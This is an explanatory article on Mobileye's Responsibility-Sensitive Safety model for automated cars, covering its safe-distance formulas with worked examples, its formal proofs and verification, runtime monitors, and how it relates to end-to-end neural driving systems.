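# Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the shift to end-to-end autonomous driving

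## The parts of a self-driving system and the terms of the dispute

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical model of safe driving for automated cars, published in 2017 by Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Its formulas set the distance a car must keep from other road users and how it must brake or steer when that distance is lost. Its designers proved that, under certain assumptions, cars do not collide if they all obey the formulas. In end-to-end driving, engineers train one neural network as a whole, largely on recordings of human driving, to turn sensor data into a planned path or a steering command. In the older approach, they build separate components for separate parts of the task. Since about 2023, much of the industry has moved towards end-to-end training.

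RSS defines what counts as safe driving, while end-to-end training is a way to produce driving, so a car could in principle use both. The shift to end-to-end training is therefore at most a partial defeat for RSS. Where the two conflict depends on how a self-driving system is put together.

### A pedestrian behind a van

Suppose a car is driving along a residential street at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. In a modular stack, separate components handle this one after another, in the order described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026). Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) deliver raw data, and a localization component works out where the car is on a stored map. Perception turns the raw data into objects. At first it reports only a stationary van, the lane and the free road ahead. Shortly after a shoulder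 or leg comes into view, it adds a pedestrian, with a position and a speed.

The resulting list is the sensing state. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, describe it as a model of the reality around the car, with the location and measurements of road users, the road structure, drivable paths and obstacles. (The two are Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer and co-authors of RSS, so what they write about rival designs comes from a competitor.)

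Prediction takes the sensing state and forecasts where each road user will be over the next several seconds. When a person has only just appeared, there is almost no past movement to extrapolate from. The planner then chooses the car's path and speed. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which introduced RSS, calls the planner a "driving policy" and defines it as a mapping from a sensing state to a driving command, such as the forward and sideways acceleration for the coming second. The control component converts that command into braking, throttle and steering.

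Much of the outcome depends on the speed the planner set before anyone was visible. If the whole chain takes half a second to react and the car then brakes at 8 m/s², the car needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 8.5 metres from 30 km/h. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes that braking rate for emergencies. Driving slower is safer, but a car that crawls past every parked van holds up traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, use a similar case, a child who runs out between parked cars, to argue that how a car balances the two must be transparent, so that society can influence it through regulation.

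An explicit sensing state makes failures easier to trace. An engineer investigating a late stop can check whether perception missed the pedestrian, prediction failed to anticipate her movement, or the planner braked too gently, then repair only that component. But the same interface also discards information. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) notes that modular stacks commonly reduce moving objects to three-dimensional boxes. If a ball rolls out from behind the van, a human driver expects a child to follow. The stack can draw that inference only if its perception engineers chose beforehand to include balls among the objects it detects.

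*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists compounding errors, handcrafted filters and mismatched objectives between components as other sources of loss along the chain. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a research survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), adds that engineers may tune perception for detection scores that are only weakly related to planning. Detecting a parked car far down the road could raise such a score as much as detecting the pedestrian at the van.

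### What training across the stages changes

End-to-end training is meant to reduce these losses. Training measures how far the network's output departs from the desired driving and adjusts every layer to reduce the error, including the layers that process the raw images. Nebot and Berrio Perez explain that the network can, in principle, develop whatever internal representation best suits the whole task. No one has to put the ball on a list anymore, because if drivers in the recordings slow down when a ball appears, the network can learn the connection. In the purest version, though, engineers can't check any point between camera and brake to see whether the system detected a pedestrian.

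How much of this transparency is lost depends on the design, because "end-to-end" now covers very different systems. Guan and colleagues call the term "overloaded". In its narrowest sense, it means a network that turns a camera image directly into a steering angle. UniAD, an influential research system from 2023, has recognisable parts for detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning, which its designers organised around the final plan. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) similarly distinguishes methods that omit perception and prediction as intermediate steps from methods that learn object detection or depth estimation as auxiliary tasks. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz describe a single network with two output branches, one for vehicle control and one for the sensing state, and accept that it is still technically end-to-end.

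On this evidence, having a sensing state does not distinguish one camp from the other. Guan and colleagues frame the design problem better by asking which interfaces must stay stable for safety, debugging and evaluation, regardless of the training method.

Opponents of end-to-end driving also use learned models. Mobileye calls its architecture a compound AI system, and its *Compound AI* (2025) describes dedicated learned models for sensing, planning and acting, combined with purpose-built algorithms. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a set of company slides, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz group Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, with Mobileye and set Tesla apart as "camera only" and "end-to-end". The slides list these two choices in separate columns, but public argument about Tesla tends to treat them as one. They are independent, since an end-to-end network can take lidar data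 as input and a modular stack can run on cameras.

### Traffic models, planners and safety specifications

Debates about RSS also confuse traffic models, planners and safety specifications. A traffic model describes what other road users will or might do. For the street with the van, it could give the probability that someone is standing behind the van, or the range of speeds at which a person could emerge. The prediction component contains a traffic model, and so does a learned world model, a network that predicts or generates how a traffic scene will develop. A planner chooses what the car does. A safety specification defines which driving is acceptable but not how the car achieves it.

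Neither a better traffic model nor a very good planner provides the specification. An excellent model might estimate the chance of a hidden pedestrian at one in a thousand, but someone must still judge whether driving at 50 km/h is an acceptable risk at those odds. A very good planner may keep its passengers safe, but without a stated standard, the only way to show this is to count crashes.

RSS is mainly a specification. Hasuo, a computer scientist who works on its logical foundations, writes that it is less about how to drive than about breaking safety down into "concrete and checkable conditions". Each rule pairs a condition on the current state of the road, such as a safe distance, with a proper response, which is a control strategy that avoids a collision if the car begins it while the condition still holds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stress that the definition does not prescribe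 an implementation. *Vision Zero* (2019), by the designers of RSS, describes its original purpose as a "safety seal" on the car's decision making.

The 2017 paper has added to the confusion because its second part also describes a planner. The planner applies reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, to a set of manoeuvres such as following one car or overtaking another. A company could discard this planner and keep the safety rules, and evidence against either is not evidence against the other.

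RSS has to make assumptions about traffic. A car surrounded by others cannot avoid a crash if they all steer into it, so no rule for that car alone can prevent every crash. The rules therefore limit what a car must be ready for. For example, a following car may assume that the car ahead will not brake harder than a set rate. Without that limit, the follower would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were stationary, and traffic could not flow normally.

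These limits matter for the pedestrian behind the van. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require a car to allow for road users it cannot detect, except in situations they define as unreasonable, and they let it assume that a hidden pedestrian will not cut in front of it. If one does, the car must respond properly as soon as she becomes visible, but it may still hit her without breaking a rule. The assumption is a way to divide responsibility, not a prediction that pedestrians never run into the road. The 2017 paper proposes that regulation set the values of such parameters.

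Since a specification is separate from a planner, engineers can combine them. Hasuo describes a safety layer in which a complex controller, possibly a black box, drives while the RSS conditions hold. When those conditions are about to fail, a decision module hands control to a simpler controller that carries out the proper response. The black box could be an end-to-end network. But the check needs distances and speeds, and a network that outputs only steering and braking does not provide them, so some perception component must still produce a sensing state. If a pedestrian is missing from that state, the check cannot apply the rules about pedestrians to that person. End-to-end driving does not contradict the RSS formulas, but its purest form removes the inputs they require, which is probably the most important connection between the two approaches.

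### Tests, levels of automation and operating conditions

Much of the research evidence comes from two kinds of test. An open-loop test compares the planner's output with what a human driver did in a recording, and the planner's output doesn't affect what happens next in the recording. In a closed-loop test, the planner's choices do affect what happens next, so braking late leaves the car closer to a pedestrian. Guan and colleagues point out that open-loop tests cannot measure how well a planner recovers from its own mistakes, and that closed-loop simulation is limited by differences between the simulator and real roads. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2017 that recordings are enough to validate sensing but not planning, because other drivers react to what the car does.

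SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise. At Level 3, the driver may stop supervising but must take over on request. At Level 4, the system doesn't need a human to take over. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its maker designed it for, such as particular districts, road types or weather. A Level 4 car drives itself only within that domain.

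Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Waymo began a Level 4 service in Austin, Texas, in March 2025, inside a bounded area that it then gradually enlarged. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can handle most of a city trip, but the driver must watch and remains responsible. The industry calls this class of system "L2++", which is not an SAE level. A low crash rate for a supervised system measures the system and the driver together, because the driver may brake when the system misses a pedestrian.

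### Chronology and open questions

End-to-end driving is older than RSS. ALVINN, a neural network from the late 1980s, mapped road images to steering commands, and in 2016 the chip maker NVIDIA showed with PilotNet that a modern network could steer on real roads using a camera. Mobileye published RSS in August 2017, when modular stacks dominated the industry. In 2023 UniAD organised a whole research stack around planning, and Tesla indicated that it would switch to a single end-to-end network. Tesla released version 12 of Full Self-Driving in 2024, which, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with one network. It began a robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025, with a safety driver in the passenger seat, and by March 2026 several other manufacturers planned supervised end-to-end systems. In late 2026 the dispute remains unresolved. Researchers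 have moved on to learned world models and to networks that combine vision, language and action, but Guan and colleagues still list assuring safety while the car drives as an unsolved problem. In its 2025 account, Mobileye kept RSS inside a compound AI system as a set of principles that "don't need to be learned".

How useful the RSS proofs are on real roads depends on how often drivers, pedestrians and sensors stay within the assumptions, and on how much more room the safe distances require than people leave in ordinary traffic. Whether end-to-end learning has made such rules unnecessary depends on whether a learned planner can reach a low enough failure rate alone or drives more safely with explicit rules around it. Settling the dispute also requires knowing which components the companies removed, since a company that advertises a single network may still run a safety layer behind it. A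 company that endorses RSS may use the formulas only to score recorded drives or to assign liability after a crash, both of which Hasuo lists among their uses. Road records provide evidence on all these questions, but the cars differ in sensors, supervision and operating area as well as in software.

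## How Responsibility-Sensitive Safety defines safe driving

### Absolute safety and the duty of care

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow from it at any later time. A car boxed in on a busy highway has no such action, because it cannot protect itself from all the cars around it. Forbidding this position would not help, since it arises on every highway with more than two lanes, and a car that had to avoid it could never drive.

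RSS therefore sets a goal that one car can meet without everyone else's cooperation. The car should never cause an accident, and it should be cautious enough to make up for reasonable mistakes by others. The idea comes from tort law, the law of compensation for harm, which imposes a duty of care on anyone whose actions could hurt someone else. Courts decide what counts as "reasonable care" case by case, usually after an accident, but a program needs the answer beforehand and in numbers. RSS is one proposal for what those numbers should express.

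Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted their interpretation of the duty to agree with how people judge fault and to permit driving that keeps traffic moving. A cautious rule that let a car change lanes only if nobody else had to adjust would prevent it from ever changing lanes in dense traffic. They also wanted engineers to be able to prove that a car follows the rules, since they did not think test mileage could establish this. Such a proof is difficult because a move that looks harmless now could make a crash unavoidable much later.

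*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), an outside study of the model's logic, describes RSS as drawing a line between assertive driving, which a society accepts, and aggressive driving, which it does not. On that reading the formulas contain a social judgement as well as physics. The judgement starts from five rules that most drivers would recognise:

1. Stay far enough back to avoid hitting the car in front.
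2. Never make a reckless cut-in.
3. Treat right of way as something other drivers give you, not something you can take.
4. Take care where you cannot see well.
5. Avoid every crash you can, unless doing so would cause another.

A computer cannot act on any of these as they stand. The rest of the model turns them into distances and limits on acceleration.

### The gap to the car ahead

In a single lane where cars only move forward, the gap between two cars is safe if they would not touch in the following worst case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car takes some time to respond and may speed up during that time. It then brakes, perhaps only moderately, until it stops.

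The formula compares two stopping distances. A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate b covers v²/(2b) before it stops, so the front car, at speed v_f, covers v_f²/(2b_max). The rear car, at speed v_r, first covers v_r ρ during the response time ρ. If it accelerates at a_accel in that time, it covers another ½ a_accel ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + ρ a_accel. From that higher speed it brakes at b_min. The gap it needs is its own total distance minus the front car's:

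d_min = [ v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max) ]₊

The small plus sign means a negative result counts as zero, which happens when the front car is much faster. b_max is the hardest braking the follower has to expect from the car ahead, and b_min is the least braking the follower must apply.

Comparing the final positions is enough because b_min is smaller than b_max. Once the two cars have the same speed, the front car loses speed faster than the rear car, and the gap keeps shrinking until both stand still. It is therefore smallest either at the start or at the very end. (If the follower braked harder than the leader, the gap could be smallest somewhere in between, and the formula would need changing.)

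For illustration, suppose both cars travel at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the response time is 1 second, the acceleration is 3.5 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s².

| Part of the formula | Follower accelerates while responding | Follower holds its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the initial speed, v_r ρ | 13.9 m | 13.9 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | 1.8 m | 0 m |
| Follower's braking distance | 37.8 m | 24.1 m |
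| Minus the leader's braking distance | −12.1 m | −12.1 m |
| Safe distance | 41.4 m | 25.9 m |

The follower needs about 41 metres, or a time headway of three seconds. Without the acceleration, it needs about 26 metres, or just under two seconds. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) compares the formula with the usual advice to new drivers to leave two to three seconds.

Most of the 15-metre difference comes from the braking distance. One second of hard acceleration takes the follower from 50 to about 63 km/h, and braking distance grows with the square of speed. The definition assumes that the computer-driven car speeds up just as the car ahead brakes because it has to cover whatever the planner is doing when the danger begins, and the planner might be closing a gap. A manufacturer whose software capped acceleration at short distances could justify a lower a_accel, and therefore a shorter gap.

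When the gap falls below d_min, the situation becomes dangerous and the proper response begins. For the first ρ seconds, the rear car's acceleration must not exceed a_accel. After that, it must brake at a rate of at least b_min until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stationary car must not set off while the situation is dangerous. The front car must not brake harder than b_max, because the rear car's safe gap depends on that limit.

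The principle that the rear driver is always at fault has exceptions. A car may roll backwards down a hill into the one behind it, or reverse quickly into a parking space. RSS has a separate rule for cars moving towards each other. Both must brake, and the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances, which allow for some acceleration during the response time. The car on the wrong side of the road must brake harder than the one in its own lane. With the values above, and a braking rate of 3 m/s² for the car in its own lane, two cars approaching each other at 50 km/h each need about 120 metres between them.

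### Sideways distance and the start of danger

Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes have no gap in the direction of travel, but this is not normally considered dangerous. RSS therefore also needs to measure the lateral distance between cars.

The worst case is similar. During the response time both cars accelerate sideways towards each other at a_lat. Then both brake sideways at b_lat until they have stopped drifting. The lateral distance is safe if a margin μ still separates them at the end. The margin allows for the small weaving that every car does, since no car holds its sideways speed at exactly zero. Let v₁ be the sideways speed of the car on the left and v₂ that of the car on the right, both positive towards the right. Then:

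d_lat = μ + [ (v₁ + v₁′) ρ/2 + v₁′² / (2 b_lat) − (v₂ + v₂′) ρ/2 + v₂′² / (2 b_lat) ]₊

Here v₁′ = v₁ + ρ a_lat and v₂′ = v₂ − ρ a_lat are the sideways speeds at the end of the response time. Each car contributes its average sideways speed during the response time multiplied by that time, plus a braking distance. With illustrative values of 1 second for ρ, 0.2 m/s² for a_lat, 0.8 m/s² for b_lat and 0.1 metres for μ, two cars that hold their lanes need 0.35 metres between them. If one of them drifts towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need about 1.13 metres.

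Real lanes bend and change width, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measure positions along and across the lane, and express the position across it as a fraction of the lane's width. A car that follows the edge of a widening lane then has no sideways speed, even though it is moving away from the lane's centre.

Two cars can collide only if they are close both lengthwise and sideways, so a situation is dangerous only when the longitudinal and lateral distances are both unsafe. Cars side by side are too close lengthwise, and cars in a queue are too close sideways, but in each case the other distance keeps them safe. The first version of RSS to circulate widely called the moment when both distances become unsafe the "blame time". The latest version of the paper calls it the "Danger Threshold", although several of its definitions still use the old term. The new name fits better because what happens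 at that moment only determines what each car must do next, and a car becomes responsible for a crash by failing to do it.

The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If it was the longitudinal distance, the cars must brake, and if it was the lateral distance, they must stop moving sideways. Both responses are meant to restore the distance that had kept the cars safe until then.

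### An unsafe cut-in, step by step

Suppose a taxi is driving at 50 km/h in the right-hand lane, and a hatchback is driving at the same speed in the left-hand lane, with its rear bumper 15 metres ahead of the taxi's front. Each car is 1.8 metres wide and sits in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, which leaves 1.7 metres between their sides. With the values used so far, the taxi would need 41 metres behind a car in its own lane, so the longitudinal distance is unsafe. The lateral distance is safe, because two cars that hold their lanes need only 0.35 metres between them. The situation is therefore not dangerous, and the taxi can carry on.

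The hatchback now starts to drift right at 0.5 m/s. The drift raises the lateral safe distance to 1.13 metres, and after a little more than a second the actual gap has shrunk to that distance. This moment is the Danger Threshold. Because the lateral distance became unsafe last, the required response is to stop moving sideways. The hatchback may continue for the one-second response time, then must slow its drift by at least 0.8 m/s². If it drifts at a steady speed during that second and then brakes as required, its sideways movement stops with almost half a metre left between the two cars' paths. The taxi isn't moving sideways, so the basic rule only forbids it to move sideways towards the hatchback and does not yet require it to slow down.

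If the hatchback keeps coming after its one-second response time, it has failed to respond properly, and the rule about avoidable crashes applies to the taxi. The taxi's software projects the hatchback's path by assuming that its acceleration stays constant or, if it is slowing, that it keeps decelerating at the same rate until it stops. The software then looks for an evasive manoeuvre, a path that would avoid a collision if the hatchback moves as projected and would end in a situation that is no longer dangerous. If a permissible one exists, the taxi must take it.

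Braking will often be enough. The taxi does not have to fall back 41 metres, because the safe distance shrinks as it slows down. At 30 km/h behind a hatchback still doing 50, it needs only about 15.5 metres, which it can reach with a few seconds of gentle braking. It could also move to the right, if there is room. To avoid causing another crash, it must not brake harder than b_max, which the car behind relies on, or exceed the sideways acceleration limit. Its first move must also respect whatever proper response it owes to every other road user.

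Suppose instead that the hatchback completes the move and brakes hard before the taxi has widened the gap, and the taxi runs into it. If the taxi followed the rules, the hatchback is responsible, even though it was hit from behind.

If the initial gap were 45 metres, the hatchback could enter the right-hand lane without creating a dangerous situation, because the longitudinal distance would still be safe when the lateral distance became unsafe. If the hatchback later slowed down and the gap fell below the limit, the taxi would have to brake, because the longitudinal distance would be the last to become unsafe. In RSS, a cut-in is reckless if a car enters another car's lane inside that car's safe distance.

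Mobileye's descriptions of RSS differ on whether a car may break traffic rules to avoid a crash. In its 2019 explanation, the car avoids a crash if it can do so "safely and legally". On its undated product page about RSS, Mobileye accepts that the car may have to break rules about lane lines or shoulders. The paper also uses the word "legal", but only to mean that a manoeuvre stays within RSS's limits. It leaves open whether a car may cross a solid line to save someone's life.

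### Right of way

At a junction, the cars' routes cross, so "ahead" and "beside" no longer have their usual meaning. Suppose a side road with a stop sign meets a main road. Every car approaching the stop sign has a high sideways speed relative to the main road, so the lateral formula alone would make drivers on the main road brake for all of them. RSS therefore gives one route priority over the other. As long as the car on the side road can still stop before it enters the main road, the distance counts as safe, and the car on the main road drives normally.

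Once the side-road car can no longer stop in time, having priority does not entitle the main-road driver to hit it. If the side-road car is nearer to the crossing point and the main-road car has enough room to stop behind it, the main-road car must brake as it would for any car in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as right of way that is given, not taken. They treat traffic lights the same way. A green light gives a route priority, but a driver with a green light must still stop for a car from the other route that is stuck in the junction, if there is room to do so.

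Some cases fit neither description, such as a car that creeps slowly past the stop line. For these, RSS calculates the period in which each car could reach the crossing point. The distance is safe as long as the two periods do not overlap. When they begin to overlap, both cars must brake after the response time.

Under the main-road rule, if a side-road car pulls out while the main-road driver still has room to stop, and that driver fails to brake, RSS holds only the main-road driver responsible. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, an early white paper, concedes that people would often put some of the blame on the car that pulled out. It defends the rule by arguing that RSS never clears an automated car that people would blame. This is true when the automated car is on the main road. But when the automated car is the one that pulls out, the rule clears it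 even though, by Mobileye's own account, people would often give it some of the blame.

That white paper applies the rules to a list of 37 crash types drawn up by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Together, these types account for about 99.4 percent of crashes involving light vehicles. Mobileye excluded types that do not involve several road users, such as vehicle failures and loss of control. For the rest, it worked out who was responsible under RSS and argued that a person would agree. This is decent evidence that the definitions can be used to assign responsibility across a wide range of crashes, but weaker evidence that the results match human judgement, because Mobileye relied on its own idea of what people would conclude.

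### Pedestrians and hidden road users

RSS applies the same ideas to pedestrians, with different numbers. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority, and RSS allows for them setting off in a straight line in any direction. With a half-second delay and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², a standing person could cover half a metre before stopping, so the car must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius. For someone running at 10 km/h, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give roughly 15 metres, but the stopping-distance formula with the same values gives only about 5. Beside a fast road with a sidewalk, the car has priority and may proceed as if people will stay on the sidewalk. If someone steps out anyway while the car still has room to stop, it must stop.

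All of this applies from the exposure time, the moment when the car could first see the other road user. At a junction where a building blocks the view, a hidden car far down the road could always be approaching so fast that pulling out would be unsafe. A car that allowed for every such possibility could hardly move, so RSS lets each driver assume an upper limit on the speed of traffic they cannot see. The limit is higher for the route with priority. A driver who wants to pull out must approach slowly enough to be safe against any car below that limit.

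Following another car raises the same problem, because there might be a stationary vehicle just beyond it. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop, or 1.5 seconds of headway, and drivers on highways often leave less. RSS therefore lets the follower assume that the car ahead is keeping a proper distance. If that car gets too close to a stationary vehicle and swerves around it at the last moment, the follower must swerve too, if it can do so safely. If it cannot, it hits the stationary vehicle, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the crash may have no clearly responsible party. The follower was entitled to its assumption, and the driver who broke the rules was not in the collision.

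Children behind parked cars are a harder case, and Mobileye's documents treat them differently. In the white paper's example, the camera first detects the child when the car is less than 0.3 metres from the child's path. Stopping from 1 m/s takes more than 0.4 metres, so a car that had to be ready for every hidden child would have to pass parked cars at less than walking pace. The white paper describes this as too defensive. It clears the car of responsibility if the car was driving at a reasonable speed, did not accelerate once the child was visible, and braked until the collision. The car's average speed from when the child became visible to the collision must also have been lower than the child's.

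The latest version of the 2017 paper does not compare speeds this way. It relies on the assumption that hidden pedestrians will not cut in, which could reverse the verdict for the pedestrian behind the van. If she runs out at 10 km/h and the car hits her at an average of 30 km/h, the car is responsible under the white paper. Under the latest version, the car may be blameless if its earlier speed was reasonable and it responded properly once she was visible. The crash is physically the same in both cases, so the verdict depends heavily on what the rule treats as reasonable.

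### From the next moment to the whole future

A planner can look ahead several seconds, but it cannot check everything that might happen on the rest of a journey. The RSS definitions are meant to make that check unnecessary.

The safe distance includes room for a complete proper response. If a car sets off when the situation is safe and the gap later shrinks to that distance, the car still has room to use up its response time, brake and stop without a collision. The response ends when the gap is safe again or the car is stationary, and a stationary car may not set off until the gap is safe. The same reasoning therefore covers the next dangerous situation and every one after it. This is a proof by induction, which proves a claim for an endless series of steps by showing that each step preserves it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for the longitudinal rule with KeYmaera X,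 a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

A car therefore only has to check whether its current distances are safe and, if they are not, whether its next command stays within the proper response. If it always passes this check and everyone else stays within the model's assumptions, it never reaches a position where a crash is unavoidable.

Considering every combination of nearby vehicles could quickly overwhelm a computer, so RSS deals with each road user separately. For each one, the software calculates the highest acceleration the car may use, and then it applies the lowest of these limits. This works because the basic rules never require a car to speed up for one neighbour while it has to slow down for another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that the method would fail if RSS also required a car to accelerate when someone approached fast from behind. If the car ahead braked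 at the same time, the two requirements would conflict, and the software would have to consider all the vehicles together.

### Why the rules work with any planner

The rules depend little on how a car chooses its actions, as the planner that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe in the second part of the paper illustrates. Planning with raw accelerations is impractical because ten sideways and ten lengthwise accelerations at each step give 100^T possible sequences over T steps. Learning the value of each tiny choice is also difficult because starting a lane change now and starting it a tenth of a second later are almost equally good.

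Their planner therefore chooses among whole manoeuvres, much as a driving teacher would describe them. They count 16 sideways goals and about 60 lengthwise goals, with three degrees of aggressiveness and five ways to time the two movements, for a total of roughly 10,000 options, however far ahead the car plans. Every tenth of a second, the planner turns options into paths that might last ten seconds and scores them, and the car follows the beginning of the best one. Machine learning can improve the scores, for instance by recognising that there is time to overtake a slow truck and still make the next exit.

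The safe distance does not depend on how the planner works. The formulas take positions and speeds as input and return limits on acceleration, whether the proposed command came from this search, a neural network or hand-written code. Suppose a learned planner proposes accelerating at 1 m/s² when its car is 38 metres behind another and both are travelling at 50 km/h. The gap is below the safe distance of 41 metres, so the situation is dangerous. The command is acceptable for the first second, but if the gap is still unsafe after that, a safety layer must replace it with braking of at least 4 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues intend such interventions for extreme cases and would prefer a planner that almost never triggers them.

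In its 2019 explanation, Mobileye describes RSS as a layer separate from "artificial intelligence-based decision-makers" and compatible with any automated driving system. The company also promises that RSS will allow assertive manoeuvres that an overcautious AI planner would have rejected. This benefit can only be indirect, because a layer that vetoes commands cannot make a planner more assertive. Engineers who trust the layer may, however, be willing to build a more assertive planner.

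Mobileye's white paper goes further and guarantees that a car with RSS will never cause an accident, whatever its driving policy. This holds only if the check can override the planner, the brakes deliver at least b_min on both wet and dry roads, and the check receives an accurate sensing state. The paper addresses sensor errors in a separate argument based on redundant sensors.

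## What has been proved about the rules, and what the proofs assume

The central theorem of RSS is that no collision can occur if every road user always responds properly to danger. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove it for cars in a single lane, then for several parallel lanes, and finally for roads where some road users cannot see each other. They call the result "utopia" because it depends on everyone's cooperation.

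If only one car follows the rules, the guarantee depends on the scene. In a single lane, a follower that responds properly will not hit the car ahead as long as that car does not brake harder than b_max or move backwards. Where other cars can swerve into a compliant car, they may still hit it, and RSS guarantees only that the compliant car will not be responsible. This is true by definition, since RSS assigns responsibility to whoever failed to respond properly. The more informative result is that when two road users who could see each other collide, at least one of them must have broken the rules. Mobileye's promise that a car with RSS will never cause an accident therefore uses "cause" in a technical sense, and the car may still be in an accident.

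### How the proof works

The one-lane proof is an induction from one safe moment to the next, and a comparison of stopping points explains why each step succeeds. Suppose both cars began to brake now, the follower at b_min and the leader at b_max. With x for a car's position along the lane, the follower would stop behind the leader if

x_r + v_r²/(2 b_min) ≤ x_f + v_f²/(2 b_max)

The left side of the inequality stays constant while the follower brakes at b_min and shrinks if it brakes harder. The right side stays constant while the leader brakes at b_max and grows if the leader brakes less. So once the follower is braking at b_min or harder, if the inequality holds at one moment, it holds from then on. After a situation becomes dangerous, the follower's projected stopping point can move forward only during the response time, and the safe distance already allows for that.

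For parallel lanes, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply similar reasoning to each pair of cars, using both lengthwise and sideways distance. They write the proof out only for lanes that share the same geometry. For junctions and merges, where routes cross, they explain why the rules for different cars cannot conflict and say it is easy to verify that the induction still works.

The proof for hidden road users uses induction on the distance between them. Two road users ten centimetres apart must see each other, so the result holds for them. If two that are further apart cannot see each other, the proof assumes that a third stands between them, closer to each than they are to each other, and already responds properly to both. Then neither of the outer two can be in a situation that the rules allow the other to ignore. But the proof does not work through the case where a building blocks the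 view, although a building is one of the paper's own examples. In that case, the result has to depend on the speed limits that drivers may assume for traffic they cannot see.

### Independent formal work

Hasuo restated RSS so that logicians could work on it. In his account, each rule pairs a condition with a proper response. The rule's designer has to show that a car will avoid a collision if it starts the response while the condition holds. The designer also has to show that the car respects the five common-sense principles during the response, because the safety proofs for other cars assume that it will. Hasuo fully proves collision avoidance for one scenario, two cars travelling in the same direction in one lane. He argues only informally that the response respects the principles, since they are not mathematical statements.

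Hasuo also proves a more general result, that a car will have no collision on a whole journey if, at every moment, either some rule's condition holds or the car is carrying out a response it began while that condition held. Engineers would therefore need a rule for every situation the car might meet. Each rule covers one scenario, such as following or crossing, and Hasuo expects a comprehensive list to take "an enormous effort". Engineers would also have to prove that a controller full of machine learning complies with the list, which he considers hard. He therefore favours a safety layer, which guarantees safety in the scenarios that have rules and leaves the others to the main controller, without a guarantee.

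The original rules are also limited to preventing collisions. A car that brakes to a halt in the middle lane of a highway complies with them, even though it should not stay there. In *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic*, Hasuo, Eberhart, Haydon and colleagues (2022) extended the method to rules that also ensure the car reaches a goal, such as a stopping place on the shoulder. This requires a sequence of manoeuvres, so they divide the scenario into smaller ones, derive a rule for each, and combine the rules in a logic designed for programs that control moving objects. The combined condition guarantees that the car reaches the shoulder without hitting anyone, again assuming others behave within set limits.

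Hasuo noted that the existing proofs were on paper, where human errors can go unnoticed, and suggested checking them with KeYmaera X. It handles hybrid systems, in which a controller makes discrete decisions while positions and speeds change continuously. The KeYmaera X proof of the lengthwise rules covers two cars travelling in the same direction and two cars approaching each other. In the second case, it uses one braking rate for both cars, while the original rule uses two. It also establishes that the safe distance is no larger than necessary, because if the cars start any closer together, a worst-case sequence within the model's limits ends in a collision. The proof does not cover sideways movement, which is harder because a car can reverse its sideways direction without changing gear.

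The proof comes with a way to generate a monitor, a short formula that compares successive states of the car with what the verified model allows. If the car accelerates when the model requires braking, the monitor raises an alarm. This is useful because a proof about a model doesn't show whether a particular car is still behaving like the model.

*Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2019) also aims at monitoring. It translates the lengthwise and sideways rules into signal temporal logic, a language for statements about how measured quantities must change over time. For example, whenever the gap changes from safe to unsafe, the follower must carry out the proper response until the gap is safe again. A monitor evaluates the statement on recorded traffic and returns a number, which is positive if the driving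 complied and negative if it did not. The size of the number indicates the margin.

The translation exposed cases that the original definitions do not settle. Hekmatnejad and colleagues sampled traffic ten times a second, and the lengthwise and sideways distances often became unsafe in the same sample. In continuous time this has zero probability, so the original rules do not provide for it. The monitor accepts either the lengthwise or the sideways response. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also had to add a requirement for recordings that begin with the cars already too close, because the inductive proof of RSS assumes a safe starting situation.

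The monitor was tested on a highway recording with 43 vehicles. In one case, a car changed lanes about 20 metres in front of another. The car behind stayed within its acceleration limit throughout but did not always brake as required after the half-second response time. The test shows that a computer can check real traffic against the rules, but it does not prove that any car will follow them.

### Slopes, curves, friction and brakes

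The proofs assume that cars can always brake at a fixed minimum rate. On a real road, how hard a car can brake depends on the tyres, the surface and the shape of the road, all of which can change during a single stop. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) worked out how this affects the following distance. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the study and employed Weast, so the criticism comes partly from within the project.

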